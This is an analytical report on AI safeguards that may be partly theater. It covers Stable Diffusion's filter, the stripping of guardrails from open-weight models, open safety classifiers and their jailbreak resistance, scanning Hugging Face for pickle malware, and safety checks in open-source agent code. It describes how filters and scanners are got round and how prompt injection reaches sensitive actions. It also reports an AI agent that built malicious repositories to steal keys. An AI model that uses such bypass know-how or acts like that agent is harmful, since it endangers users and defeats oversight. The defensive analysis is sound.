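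Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker*, part of a programming book, wrongly describes the filter as screening for "NSFW, violent, or unsafe content". If a specialist writing for programmers made this mistake, a small company adding a picture generator to a children's website could hardly be expected to avoid it.

The filter is partly theater. It works to some extent against one harm, but its name also reassures people about harms it doesn't address. Researchers needed years of emissions data to discover that the Responsible Care logo had the same problem, whereas the filter's makers could have prevented the misunderstanding by writing "this filter checks for sexual content only".

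There is no evidence that the maintainers meant to deceive anyone. A copy of the Stable Diffusion model card, posted on Hugging Face as *sd nsfw*, describes the filter's concepts as "intentionally hidden". The maintainers acknowledged to Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect, and said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers considered this a valid reason but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. That reason also does not justify hiding the filter's scope, because a developer can name a category without printing explicit words.

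Secrecy protected very little here, because a minute of computing undid most of it. Rando and colleagues cite the old rule in computer security that a system should not depend on keeping its components secret. They make a similar complaint about OpenAI's closed image generator, DALL·E, whose filter OpenAI had described in general terms without giving the exact concepts. But outsiders couldn't inspect DALL·E's code. Stable Diffusion's code was open to inspection, and the gap in its filter came to light within about two months of the public release.

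### Safeguards that users can switch off

People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can turn the filter off with an ordinary setting. One participant in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for a programming course, wrote that the setting was only for experimentation and research. He asked others not to use it for anything public-facing and warned that doing so might breach the model's license.

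A common objection is that any safeguard its user can switch off is theater. Whether this is right depends on the threat model.

A user may see nudity by accident. A teacher who asks for a picture of a Roman bath, for example, may get more than she wanted. She has no reason to turn off a filter that is there for her benefit, so its value to her depends on whether it is on by default and how much it catches. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) rejected the filter as a research instrument because of its many false alarms, but judged it suitable for warning users and keeping inappropriate pictures off the screen.

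Even as a guard against accidents, a filter can fail without anyone switching it off. According to the documentation for a related program, Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the field that flags unsafe pictures is empty if "safety checking could not be performed". A careful programmer would withhold the pictures in that case, but one who takes an empty field to mean the pictures are safe has built a fail-open system, perhaps without realizing it.

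Even a filter with perfect recall would not stop deliberate misuse, because a person who wants to make abusive pictures on a private computer can turn it off before starting. The filter doesn't deter them either, since nobody risks anything by changing a setting at home. At most, it can put off people who don't bother to look for the setting.

The person who wants to misuse a model doesn't always control it. If a company runs Stable Diffusion behind a website, visitors can send it requests but can't change its settings. A malicious visitor therefore can't turn off the filter, and how well it works against them depends on its accuracy. A removable safeguard is theater when its makers present it as protection against people who can remove it, but it can still be a real safeguard against everyone else.

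The same reasoning applies to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that people had used free software to make thousands of altered open-weight models without their original protections. The Irish Times republished the article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Mitch Ashley, an industry analyst quoted in *Free software easily strips guardrails from Meta, Google's open AI models*, concluded that safety controls "are not durable if they can be stripped after release". That is true of deliberate misuse. It also matters to a business that downloads an altered model from a stranger, which Ashley calls a supply chain problem. But refusals still have some value for someone who runs the original model and doesn't want to change it.

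Developers who take deliberate misuse seriously can choose safeguards that are harder to remove from the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards for open-weight models into five stages: training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. Stable Diffusion's filter belongs to the deployment stage. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent much more misuse than any output filter. Users can't restore what a model never learned by changing a setting, although someone with suitable pictures and enough computing power may be able to teach it later.

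Developers can also evaluate a model by assuming its safeguards will fail. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one the way an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and hacking. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that in most evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to matching the altered version without any such training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

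This is a better claim than "our model refuses dangerous requests" because it would still be true after someone removed the refusals. But it is a comparison, so if every developer shows only that a new model is barely more dangerous than the last one, the danger can still grow a good deal over ten releases.

### The case for open safeguards

Many people who build open safeguards are not trying to stop determined attackers. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. In the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) deal mainly with unintentional harm and deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and leave out motivated, experienced adversaries. They think debates about openness focus on malicious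 builders and users and overlook the careless deployments and well-meaning developers that cause many of today's most pressing problems.

Within that scope, the argument for openness is strong. Outsiders can examine an open filter and find its failures, and communities can adapt it to their own languages and rules. Developers who run their own copy also don't have to worry that a supplier will suddenly change it. François and colleagues mention Perspective, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Researchers found that it rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Users can't download Perspective's model, and they had to discover this difference through their own tests.

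The proceedings also describe the filters' weaknesses. Filters produce false positives and false negatives, slow a system down and can treat harmless remarks about minorities as abuse. Most handle only text, and many only English. Developers complained that they often couldn't tell why a filter had blocked something, as happened to Boykis with the dolphins. Only two of the 20 filters and filtering tools in the convening's comparison gave a reason for their decisions.

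OpenAI addressed part of this complaint in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers (models that sort content into categories). Developers traditionally train a classifier on thousands of labeled examples, from which it learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content without being given the rule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the new models instead take a written policy and the content to check, and return a decision with the reasoning behind it. A game forum, for example, can write a policy about cheating and revise it later without retraining the model.

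This design largely removes the problem of hidden scope, at least for the developer, who wrote the policy. The forum's visitors still depend on the developer to publish it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy.

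OpenAI also published accuracy figures. In its hardest test, the models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3 percent of texts and the smaller one for 43.6 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for OpenAI's internal tool. Accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than these figures, because a classifier that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. On two simpler public tests, both models had F1 scores of about 80 percent or slightly higher. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

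An outside comparison gives a similar impression. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found that the smaller model was harder to get around than Llama Guard, Meta's open classifier, but easier to get around than the method the paper proposes. The comparison with Llama Guard is more trustworthy, because researchers have an interest in their own method beating its rivals.

### The "false sense of security" objection

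A week after the release, *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, Fortune, 2025) reported that some experts feared the classifiers would give companies a false sense of security. The concern is that an attacker who has a classifier's weights can study it at leisure and prepare a prompt that gets past it. David Krueger, a professor of AI safety, said that openness "can help attackers as well as defenders".

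OpenAI's figures lend this some support. One test checked whether a user's message could make the model say a phrase that its instructions prohibited. The larger safeguard model resisted 72.8 percent of the time and the smaller one 51.2 percent, and both did worse than the ordinary gpt-oss models they were built from. The test measured behavior in conversation, a use OpenAI advises against for these models, so the rates may differ when they classify content. But a company that filters messages from hostile strangers should test its filter for this weakness before relying on it.

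Other experts in the same article thought the release was worthwhile. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected short-term pain followed by stronger defenses, as more people studied how the classifiers fail. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said determined attackers would succeed anyway. His group had recently stumbled on a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95 percent of the time. He considered open classifiers useful against "the less-determined folks", roughly the same people the Columbia Convening had in mind.

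Krueger and Trager therefore agree more than the headline suggests. Both expect a skilled attacker to get through, but they disagree about how much that matters. Whether customers get a false sense of security depends mostly on whether their suppliers promise protection against skilled attackers or only against ordinary abuse. Nolan's article offers no evidence of how customers understood the release.

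John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, fears that the whole industry might adopt OpenAI's safety standards, which, like any such standards, reflect the values of the organization that wrote them. This is less of a concern with a classifier that can apply any policy than with one that has fixed categories, but busy developers may well copy whatever example policy comes with the more flexible classifier.

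### Documentation in 2025 and 2026

The best recent releases document what the 2022 filter left out. For example, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the technical report for Google's image filter of the same name, gives the full wording of the filter's three default policies and the precision and recall for each on about 500 test pictures per category.

| Category | What the policy forbids | Precision | Recall |
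|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Explicit or graphic sexual acts | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| Dangerous content | Encouraging or enabling real-world harm, such as building explosives | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| Violence and gore | Shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence | 80.3% | 90.4% |

The report also says that the filter was not designed for harmless pictures made harmful by text written across them, or for conversations that mix text and pictures. Developers can supply their own policies, but Google trained the filter only for these three.

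Google generated the test pictures with a process similar to the one that produced part of the training data, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic. On pictures from UnsafeBench, which Google relabeled to fit its own policies, the F1 score for sexual content was 64.2 percent, compared with 88.6 percent on the internal test. The filter still beat the three other models in that comparison. Because Google published both results, developers can see how far performance may fall on unfamiliar pictures.

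The Columbia Convening's comparison table can also serve as a template for this kind of documentation. It has columns for risks covered, input types, languages, license, evaluation results and whether users can customize the filter. A completed entry for the Stable Diffusion filter would have listed "sexual content" under risks covered, which would have made the misunderstanding about violence much less likely.

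OpenAI went further in March 2026 by publishing ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six areas, including graphic violence, graphic sexual content and dangerous challenges. Developers can read and edit the text that the classifier applies. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and says they don't reflect all of its internal rules.

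Image models have improved less evenly. Black Forest Labs, founded by researchers who helped create Stable Diffusion, makes the FLUX family of open-weight image models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes filtering training data, further training against abuse, and licenses that require users of its most capable models to run filters. The company also hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts meant to produce sexual pictures of children or of real people without their consent. Black Forest Labs reports that its models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models.

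That is far more testing than anyone published for the 2022 filter, but Black Forest Labs paid for it and gives the results relative to the worst model, so readers can't tell how often FLUX.2 failed. The company also states that the evaluation couldn't directly measure what happens when someone modifies the model, which is the main threat from deliberate misuse. It expects its protections to be harder to remove than those of other models, but this remains untested.

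Other documents for the same model family leave gaps. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), an independent survey of what developers disclose, found that FLUX.2 [dev] has a model card with information about risks, but found no research paper or data sheet. NVIDIA's *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev*, which covers an earlier model, repeats the developers' statement that they removed "multiple categories" of NSFW content from the training data, but its fields describing that data are marked "Undisclosed". As in 2022, readers can't tell what "NSFW" covers.

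NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* tells users of one of the smallest FLUX.2 models to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. This is honest, and it matters because Black Forest Labs released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't require any filter.

The old problem is now clearest in the filters that Black Forest Labs supplies for people to run themselves. The company's post lists the types of content it filters on its own hosted service, including sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and self-harm. But it says only that the downloadable filters help to detect "violative or infringing activity". A developer who wants to know whether that includes gore would have to look elsewhere or test the filters.

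## Malware scanning of shared model files

Stable Diffusion's filter checked the pictures a model produced, but a model file can do harm before the model runs, because opening a file in some formats runs code its author chose. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, scans uploaded files for such code and shows visitors the results. The scans catch many attacks, but people can easily overestimate what a clean result shows.

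### How opening a file can run code

To share a trained model, a developer has to save its parameters and other objects from a running program to a file, and whoever downloads the file has to load them back into a program. Python, the language most AI developers use, includes a module called pickle for this purpose. PyTorch, a popular library for training models, uses pickle by default.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order. Most of them build simple things such as numbers, text and lists. But developers also save custom objects, and Python may need to call a function from a library to rebuild those. Pickle therefore has instructions to import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models, so an attacker can write a file that imports a function for running operating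 system commands and uses it to copy the user's passwords to the attacker's server.

A user may not notice when a model file runs malicious code. In a demonstration in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a doctored file runs an added line of code, then loads the original data as usual. The added code has the same permissions as the program that opened the file. If Larkspur's user downloads a malicious model to sort email, its code can reach the user's mail and payment details before the model reads any messages. The ethics engine would not help even if it worked, because it reviews actions the model proposes, and this code runs without involving the model.

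*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have publicized the danger of pickle files since 2011, and that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use the format.

### What Hugging Face scans and what it shows

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever somebody uploads or changes it. One scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, which recognizes many dangerous files but not pickle attacks. Another scan reads the list of functions a pickle file would import, without running the file. The site displays this list next to the file and highlights anything suspicious.

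The site also shows results from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code in a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner examines how the file uses that code.

A scanned file gets a badge marked "ok" or "infected". If a file has no badge, its scan may be waiting, running or broken, and the visitor can't tell which. When a scan finds an unsafe file, the page displays a warning.

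The import scan uses PickleScan, an open-source tool. Its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three possible outcomes: the scan found malware, the scan failed, or the "scan did not find malware". Hugging Face says that its scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and that users are responsible for checking files themselves. An "ok" badge therefore means only that a scanner finished and recognized nothing dangerous. It's possible that no person examined the file, that the file doesn't contain the model its name indicates, or that something else in the repository is harmful.

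Scan results are described less carefully as they are passed on. Hugging Face's malware page advises owners to delete a suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, from Cloudsmith, a company that helps businesses control which software their developers download, offers customers a rule that rejects any model Hugging Face's scan did not mark "SAFE". The rule sensibly blocks models that have no result yet. But a company that relies on it alone is treating a scan that found no malware as sufficient reason to run a stranger's code.

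### Why PickleScan's blocklist keeps failing

PickleScan compares the functions that a file imports with a blocklist of dangerous ones. This catches the functions an attacker would try first. But Python has a huge number of libraries, and any of them might contain a function that can run a command, directly or through another function. A complete blocklist would have to include every such function, even those in libraries not yet written. In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, the security company Trail of Bits calls this impossible in practice.

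The blocklist also raises false alarms. Python's "getattr" function, which looks up a part of an object, is useful to attackers, but ordinary models often use it too. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) cites earlier research estimating that about 98 percent of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face were harmless. Users who have seen dozens of such warnings have little reason to take the next one seriously.

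Since 2025, PickleScan has repeatedly had gaps that were later repaired. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that PickleScan had missed, and notified Hugging Face of them on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face quickly removed the models, and PickleScan was then improved. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

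On December 2, 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* disclosed three flaws in PickleScan that could let malicious files pass as safe. The flaws, CVE-2025-10155, CVE-2025-10156 and CVE-2025-10157, each have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. JFrog had reported them on June 29, and the maintainers fixed all three in version 0.0.31 on September 2, so users had three months to update before the details became public. JFrog does not describe any real attack that used them.

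OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456*, an advisory in a public vulnerability database, covers another weakness in every version before 1.0.4, including the one that fixed the three earlier flaws. Its suggestions include treating unknown functions as dangerous by default and switching to an allowlist. Either would change the design, whereas adding another name to the blocklist only blocks the latest attack.

JFrog still prefers blocklists. It argues that a dedicated research team can keep a blocklist up to date, and that an overly strict allowlist slows developers down until they bypass it or switch it off. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but it is right that developers switch off strict loaders.

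### What a scan of 105,000 models found in 2026

Ali and Case ran the most recent large test in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). They built ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in a separate process and monitors it for harmful behavior, such as sending private files to another computer. They used it to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600.

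PickleScan 1.0.4 detected 23 of the 41. Hugging Face's malware scan had flagged only six at the time and partly flagged one more.

These numbers probably understate how well scanning works against ordinary malware. Most of the 41 appear to be test files that researchers built to get past scanners, many with "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names. Ali and Case identified only two as real malware. Hugging Face's scan had flagged one, which collected information about the victim's computer and sent it out. The scan had missed the other, which gave an attacker remote control and was downloaded 108 times in three days. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of hearing about it.

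Flagging a model did not necessarily remove it. All six flagged models, including the real malware, were still on the site in September 2026. A warning on a web page can help visitors, but many programs download models automatically, and their users may never see the warning.

To measure how much work false alarms create, Ali and Case also ran PickleScan and three similar scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners together flagged 565. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and confirmed eight as malicious, a combined precision of 1.4 percent. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Malicious models are so rare that even a fairly accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless ones.

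### Whether the scanning was theater

PickleScan is a partial safeguard that does reduce harm. It caught 79 of the 84 malicious files in an older set, some real and some made for testing. It is free, usually takes seconds or less, and stops people who copy a well-known attack without changing it.

Scanning is much weaker against a careful attacker, who can download PickleScan, test a malicious model with it and upload the file only once the scan comes back clean. Even if Hugging Face later discovers the file, the attacker may lose only a free account.

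The scan becomes safety theater when users take "ok" to mean "safe". They may then open a file they would otherwise have avoided, or open it on a computer full of passwords instead of an isolated one. Hugging Face publishes the necessary warnings in its documentation, but the badge appears next to the file. Cloudsmith's rule shows that at least one company encourages others to rely on the result, but neither Hugging Face nor the researchers who tested the scanners measured how ordinary users understand it. A label such as "PickleScan 1.0.4 found no known threats" would be more accurate and take almost no work to add.

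### Allowlists and learned detection

Trail of Bits makes Fickling, a tool that can check pickle files against an allowlist of imports. To build the list, its developers examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and found that most used the same few functions. They added the harmless ones to the list. When a program loads a file with this protection on, Fickling stops the process as soon as the file tries to import anything else, so it can block an attack that nobody has seen before.

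Trail of Bits reports that Fickling caught 100 percent of malicious files and correctly passed 99 percent of clean ones. The developers ran the test themselves and made the malicious files by inserting attacks into files from the clean set, so the test covered only attacks they had thought of. The clean files and the files used to build the allowlist both came from public Hugging Face repositories, so unusual models would probably be wrongly flagged more often. Even a 1 percent error rate would block about 1,000 harmless models out of 105,000.

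Outside tests of Fickling gave much worse and very inconsistent results. The table shows how Fickling and other tools performed when Ali and Case ran them on files that Kellas and colleagues had collected.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Clean files wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 75 | 16 |
| PickleBall | A separate allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
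| ModelShield | Watches the model run | 47 | 0 |
| Fickling | Analyzes the instructions | 2 | 252 |

Fickling could not read many of these files. But Ohayon and colleagues tested it on nearly the same collection and found that it caught 88 percent of the malicious files and passed 57 percent of the clean ones. The two teams probably ran the tool or counted unreadable files differently, and their results show how much a scanner's score depends on its setup. Neither team describes using the allowlist, so the results don't refute Trail of Bits' figures.

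Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, for example by only printing a message. Others failed to run because they were defective or needed software that the test computer lacked. A real attack could escape detection in the same way if it waited for a particular date or type of computer. Ali and Case recommend using ModelShield alongside scanners that read files without running them.

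A strict allowlist can block harmless models, as PickleBall did in its 51 false alarms. Kellas and colleagues, who created PickleBall, also studied the loader that PyTorch now uses by default, which accepts only a short list of PyTorch's own functions. They found that of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15 percent) contained a model that this loader would refuse.

The text-analysis library flair is one of those affected. Its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list, so its maintainers turned the restricted loader off. Anyone loading a popular flair model then had to rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which marked some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless. Few users would do that, so in practice their only protection was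 the scanner's mistaken warning.

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, calculates what share of a file's instructions belongs to each type and gives those shares to a classifier trained on labeled examples of malicious and clean files. Because it doesn't rely on a list of functions, it can flag an attack that uses an unfamiliar function if the file's overall pattern still looks unusual.

SafePickle's developers collected 648 clean and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained the classifier on some of them and tested it on the rest. The best version caught 87.5 percent of the malicious files and passed 97 percent of the clean ones. The developers report an F1 score of 90 percent, compared with at most 63 percent for existing scanners. However, the 90 percent appears to average the scores for malicious and clean files, while the scanners' figures cover malicious files only. SafePickle's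 detection rates imply an F1 score of about 82 percent for malicious files alone, which is still clearly better than the existing scanners' scores.

The clean files in that collection may also have been unusually hard to classify. PickleScan wrongly flagged all of them, although it passed 93 percent of the clean files in the PickleBall collection.

SafePickle did much worse on files from outside its own dataset. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own files and tested it on the PickleBall collection, it caught 93 percent of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39 percent of the clean ones. They reported an F1 score of 81 percent, below PickleScan's 87 percent. If they tested it on the whole collection, which they counted as 82 malicious and 255 clean files, those rates would give an F1 score of about 59 percent, and more than half of the flagged files would have been harmless.

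SafePickle detected all nine files that its developers had recreated from published research on evading scanners, and all five real malicious files in another small test. The developers released their data but not their proprietary code, so outsiders would have to rebuild the tool to check these results. They also left to later work the question of how well SafePickle detects files designed specifically to fool it.

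### Removing the capability

Every scanner has to determine correctly whether a file will misuse pickle's ability to call functions. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids this problem because its files hold a model's numbers and the information needed to arrange them, but no instructions for Python to carry out. Loading one therefore requires no blocklist or allowlist of functions. The software that reads the file could still contain a bug, but reviewers can examine one small program far more thoroughly than a scanner can examine millions of uploads. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, citing independent audits.

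Trail of Bits and JFrog both recommend safetensors over pickle, even though each makes a pickle scanner. This advice is more convincing than their test results, because vendors have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

Adoption of safetensors has been slow. Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 45 percent contained a pickle model, and 21 percent offered models only as pickle. Users downloaded repositories containing pickle more than 2.1 billion times a month. Most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count does not record which file people opened.

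Pickle files also outnumber safetensors files in more recent upload figures. Ohayon and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that users had added more than 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files in the previous two quarters. Some of those pickle files hold only training settings, which a popular library saves automatically, so the figures overstate how many new models depend on pickle.

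Developers still use pickle partly out of habit and partly for convenience. Pickle can save a whole model in one file, while safetensors stores only the numbers, so the code for using them has to come from somewhere else. Developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file in place for users with older software. Hugging Face's documentation hasn't helped. In July 2026, almost four years after safetensors was released, *Pickle Scanning* still described it as something the company was "experimenting with".

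The separate code is also the main remaining danger. If a well-known library supplies it, the user has to trust only that library. But some repositories supply their own Python files, and a safe format for the numbers doesn't restrict what those files do. Libraries usually ask for the user's permission before running them, but that check can fail. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, that let a malicious repository run code on any computer that loaded it.

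Attackers already use methods other than pickle files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings about 13 repositories that an AI agent created in November 2026 to steal passwords and keys. One contained only malicious code and supporting files, with no model, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

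In the same month, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, described a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a format often used to run language models on personal computers. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times, but the title is wrong to equate downloads with victims. In the main campaign, the malware was inside the model file but needed a further step to start, whereas a malicious pickle can run as soon as a program loads it.

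Users get the full benefit of safetensors only if they make sure the program loads the safetensors file instead of an old pickle file beside it, and refuse to run any code from the repository.

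## Safety checks in the code of open-source agents

A model file with no malicious code can still do damage when an agent uses it. The agent turns the model's replies into commands, emails and payments, and its code determines which of them are carried out. In 2026, two research teams read that code in popular open-source agents. One recorded which safeguards the projects contained, and the other compared the safeguards with what each program needed.

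### Counting safeguards in 157 projects

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. Each had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The researchers searched for phrases such as "AI agent" and "browser agent" and got 5,852 results, including duplicates. They kept projects that used a language model, included something a user could install or run, and gave the model some way to act, such as editing files. Nearly half of the 157 were coding tools.

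Reviewers read each project's documentation, settings, code and tests. They recorded where the agent can act, what limits its actions, what the developers test, and how untrusted material might lead to a sensitive action. For Larkspur, they would have listed the email, file and payment functions, the ethics engine, the engine's automatic tests, and the chance that instructions hidden in an email lead to a payment. They had to base every label on something in the repository. They developed the labels as they worked, by describing recurring features on cards and grouping similar cards.

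Almost all the projects (152) gave the model several ways to do the same kind of thing. For example, an agent might be able to delete a file with its file tool or by running a command, and limiting the file tool does little if the agent can still delete the file with a command. Of those 152 projects, 142 had some approval or authorization control, 106 had a sandbox (a confined environment that limits what a program can reach) or similar isolation, and 101 had rules about permitted actions.

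Tests that imitate an attacker were far less common.

| Kind of test | Projects (of 157) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 |
| Safety-oriented tests, such as whether a forbidden website stays blocked | 95 |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and exercises resembling an attack | 78 |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or red-team tests | 8 |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, a jailbreak is a request worded to get around the model's restrictions, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker. The difference between 95 and 8 matters because most safety-oriented tests check one boundary at a time. The developers of browser-use, an agent that controls a web browser, test that it blocks forbidden sites and removes password fields from what the model sees. These tests are good, but a hostile page might still persuade the agent to do something harmful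 on a permitted site, and the reviewers found no adversarial test for that. They found a path from untrusted material to a sensitive action in 45 projects and reported that 97.8 percent of the affected projects had no adversarial tests, which fits 44 out of 45.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether safeguards are present, not whether they work, which limits what the figure of 142 can show. Their approval and authorization category includes the confirmation questions that some agents ask before acting and the access tokens that Cherry Studio, a desktop assistant, requires from programs connecting to it. Those tokens control which programs can connect, but not what the model does. A project also counts if its control covers only one of several routes. Larkspur's ethics engine could have received a label too, since the file exists and has tests.

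An agent can have a safety check that is not on by default. The reviewers credit Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, with cleaning environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to another and which often include passwords and keys. One passage in its configuration guide describes this cleaning as automatic, but the guide's list of settings shows it as off by default. Both could be true if the cleaning is automatic only in some circumstances. A user would have to read the code or run a test to find out.

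The counts are somewhat uncertain. The team used a language model to help find relevant files, though people checked the results by hand. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed, so another team might get noticeably different totals. Some developers may also run adversarial tests privately. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 142 projects versus 8.

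Dai and colleagues recommend tests that fail when someone removes the safeguard. Larkspur's tests call the ethics engine directly, so they pass whether or not the main loop uses it. A better test would ask the whole agent to make a forbidden payment and check that no money moved.

### What a program needs when it calls a model

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether agents' checks are adequate. They studied 40 open-source agent systems, each with more than 5,000 stars, and found 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

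Unlike an ordinary function, whose code determines what it does, a model can reply differently from run to run, and text in the request can steer its reply. The surrounding program therefore has to check that a reply is acceptable before using it. This check matters most when the reply decides what the program does next or runs as code. Of the 917 separate outputs that the researchers traced, 48 percent could do one or the other. In 73 percent of those cases, only the program or another model used the output, so nobody saw it before it took effect.

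Weng and colleagues describe what each call site needs as a contract, a long-standing idea in software engineering. A contract states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what must be true afterward. For a call to a model, it has three parts:

- Conditions before the call determine whether the program should send the request, and with which inputs.
- Conditions in the prompt tell the model what to do and what form the reply should take.
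- Conditions after the reply determine what the program accepts.

Each condition also has an assurance level, which depends on what it would take to break the condition. The table applies the three levels to a rule that Larkspur must not make payments while summarizing newsletters.

| Assurance level | How Larkspur would enforce the rule | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the model not to make payments | A mistake by the model, or a newsletter with hidden instructions |
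| Code-checked | The program rejects any payment the model proposes during this task | A bug in the check |
| Capability-bound | The program gives the model no payment function during this task | Nothing the model writes |

The 40 systems imposed 5,017 conditions and enforced 78 percent of them through code or by limiting capabilities. But two-thirds of the conditions stated in prompts had no enforcement outside the prompt. Code can't verify some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. Another 268 concerned only the form of the reply, which code could easily have checked. In TradingAgents, a financial agent, one prompt sets a limit of eight market indicators and requires their exact names, but the program doesn't check the number or the names.

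Calls that steered the program were the riskiest, but in 18 of the 23 systems where researchers could compare them with other calls, they had no stronger protection.

### Finding checks that aren't there

Reading a program shows which checks it has, but not which ones it needs. Someone who reads the code first may also come to accept its omissions as normal. Weng and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work among four AI agents that saw different material:

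1. The first agent read the code and described what the call was for, leaving out how the program currently checked it. Every sentence had to remain true even if the developers replaced the prompt, the reply format and all the checks.
2. The second agent saw only that description. It listed ways the job could go wrong and proposed conditions to prevent them. It kept a condition only if it could give a concrete failure that would happen otherwise, if the condition blocked no legitimate reply, and if no other condition already covered it.
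3. The third agent read the code without seeing the proposed conditions, and listed the checks that existed.
4. The fourth agent compared the two lists. It marked each expected condition as satisfied, partly covered, enforced too late or too weakly, missing, or contradicted by the code.

For Larkspur's ethics engine, the first agent might write that the call "decides whether a proposed payment may go ahead". The second agent has never seen the list of twenty forbidden words, so it has no reason to think a word search is enough. It might ask for a check that the payee and amount match an invoice the user has received. The fourth agent would then find no such check in the code.

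The researchers calculated how much of its contract each call site met:

share met = expected conditions satisfied / all expected conditions

A site meets its whole contract only if this share is 1. Only 26 of the 492 sites with expected conditions (5.3 percent) did so, and the median site met a third of its contract. The programs looked well protected by the simpler measure of whether checks exist, since 82 percent of call sites had code checks both before the call and after the reply.

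Programs did worst at checking the model's replies. Code enforced 97 percent of the conditions that programs imposed after the reply, but 72 percent of the conditions the researchers expected there were unmet. Programs often checked whether they could read a reply, but much less often whether its content was acceptable, for instance whether the model had chosen one of the tools on offer. Capability limits were also rare, appearing in only 25 percent of the cases where the expected contract called for one.

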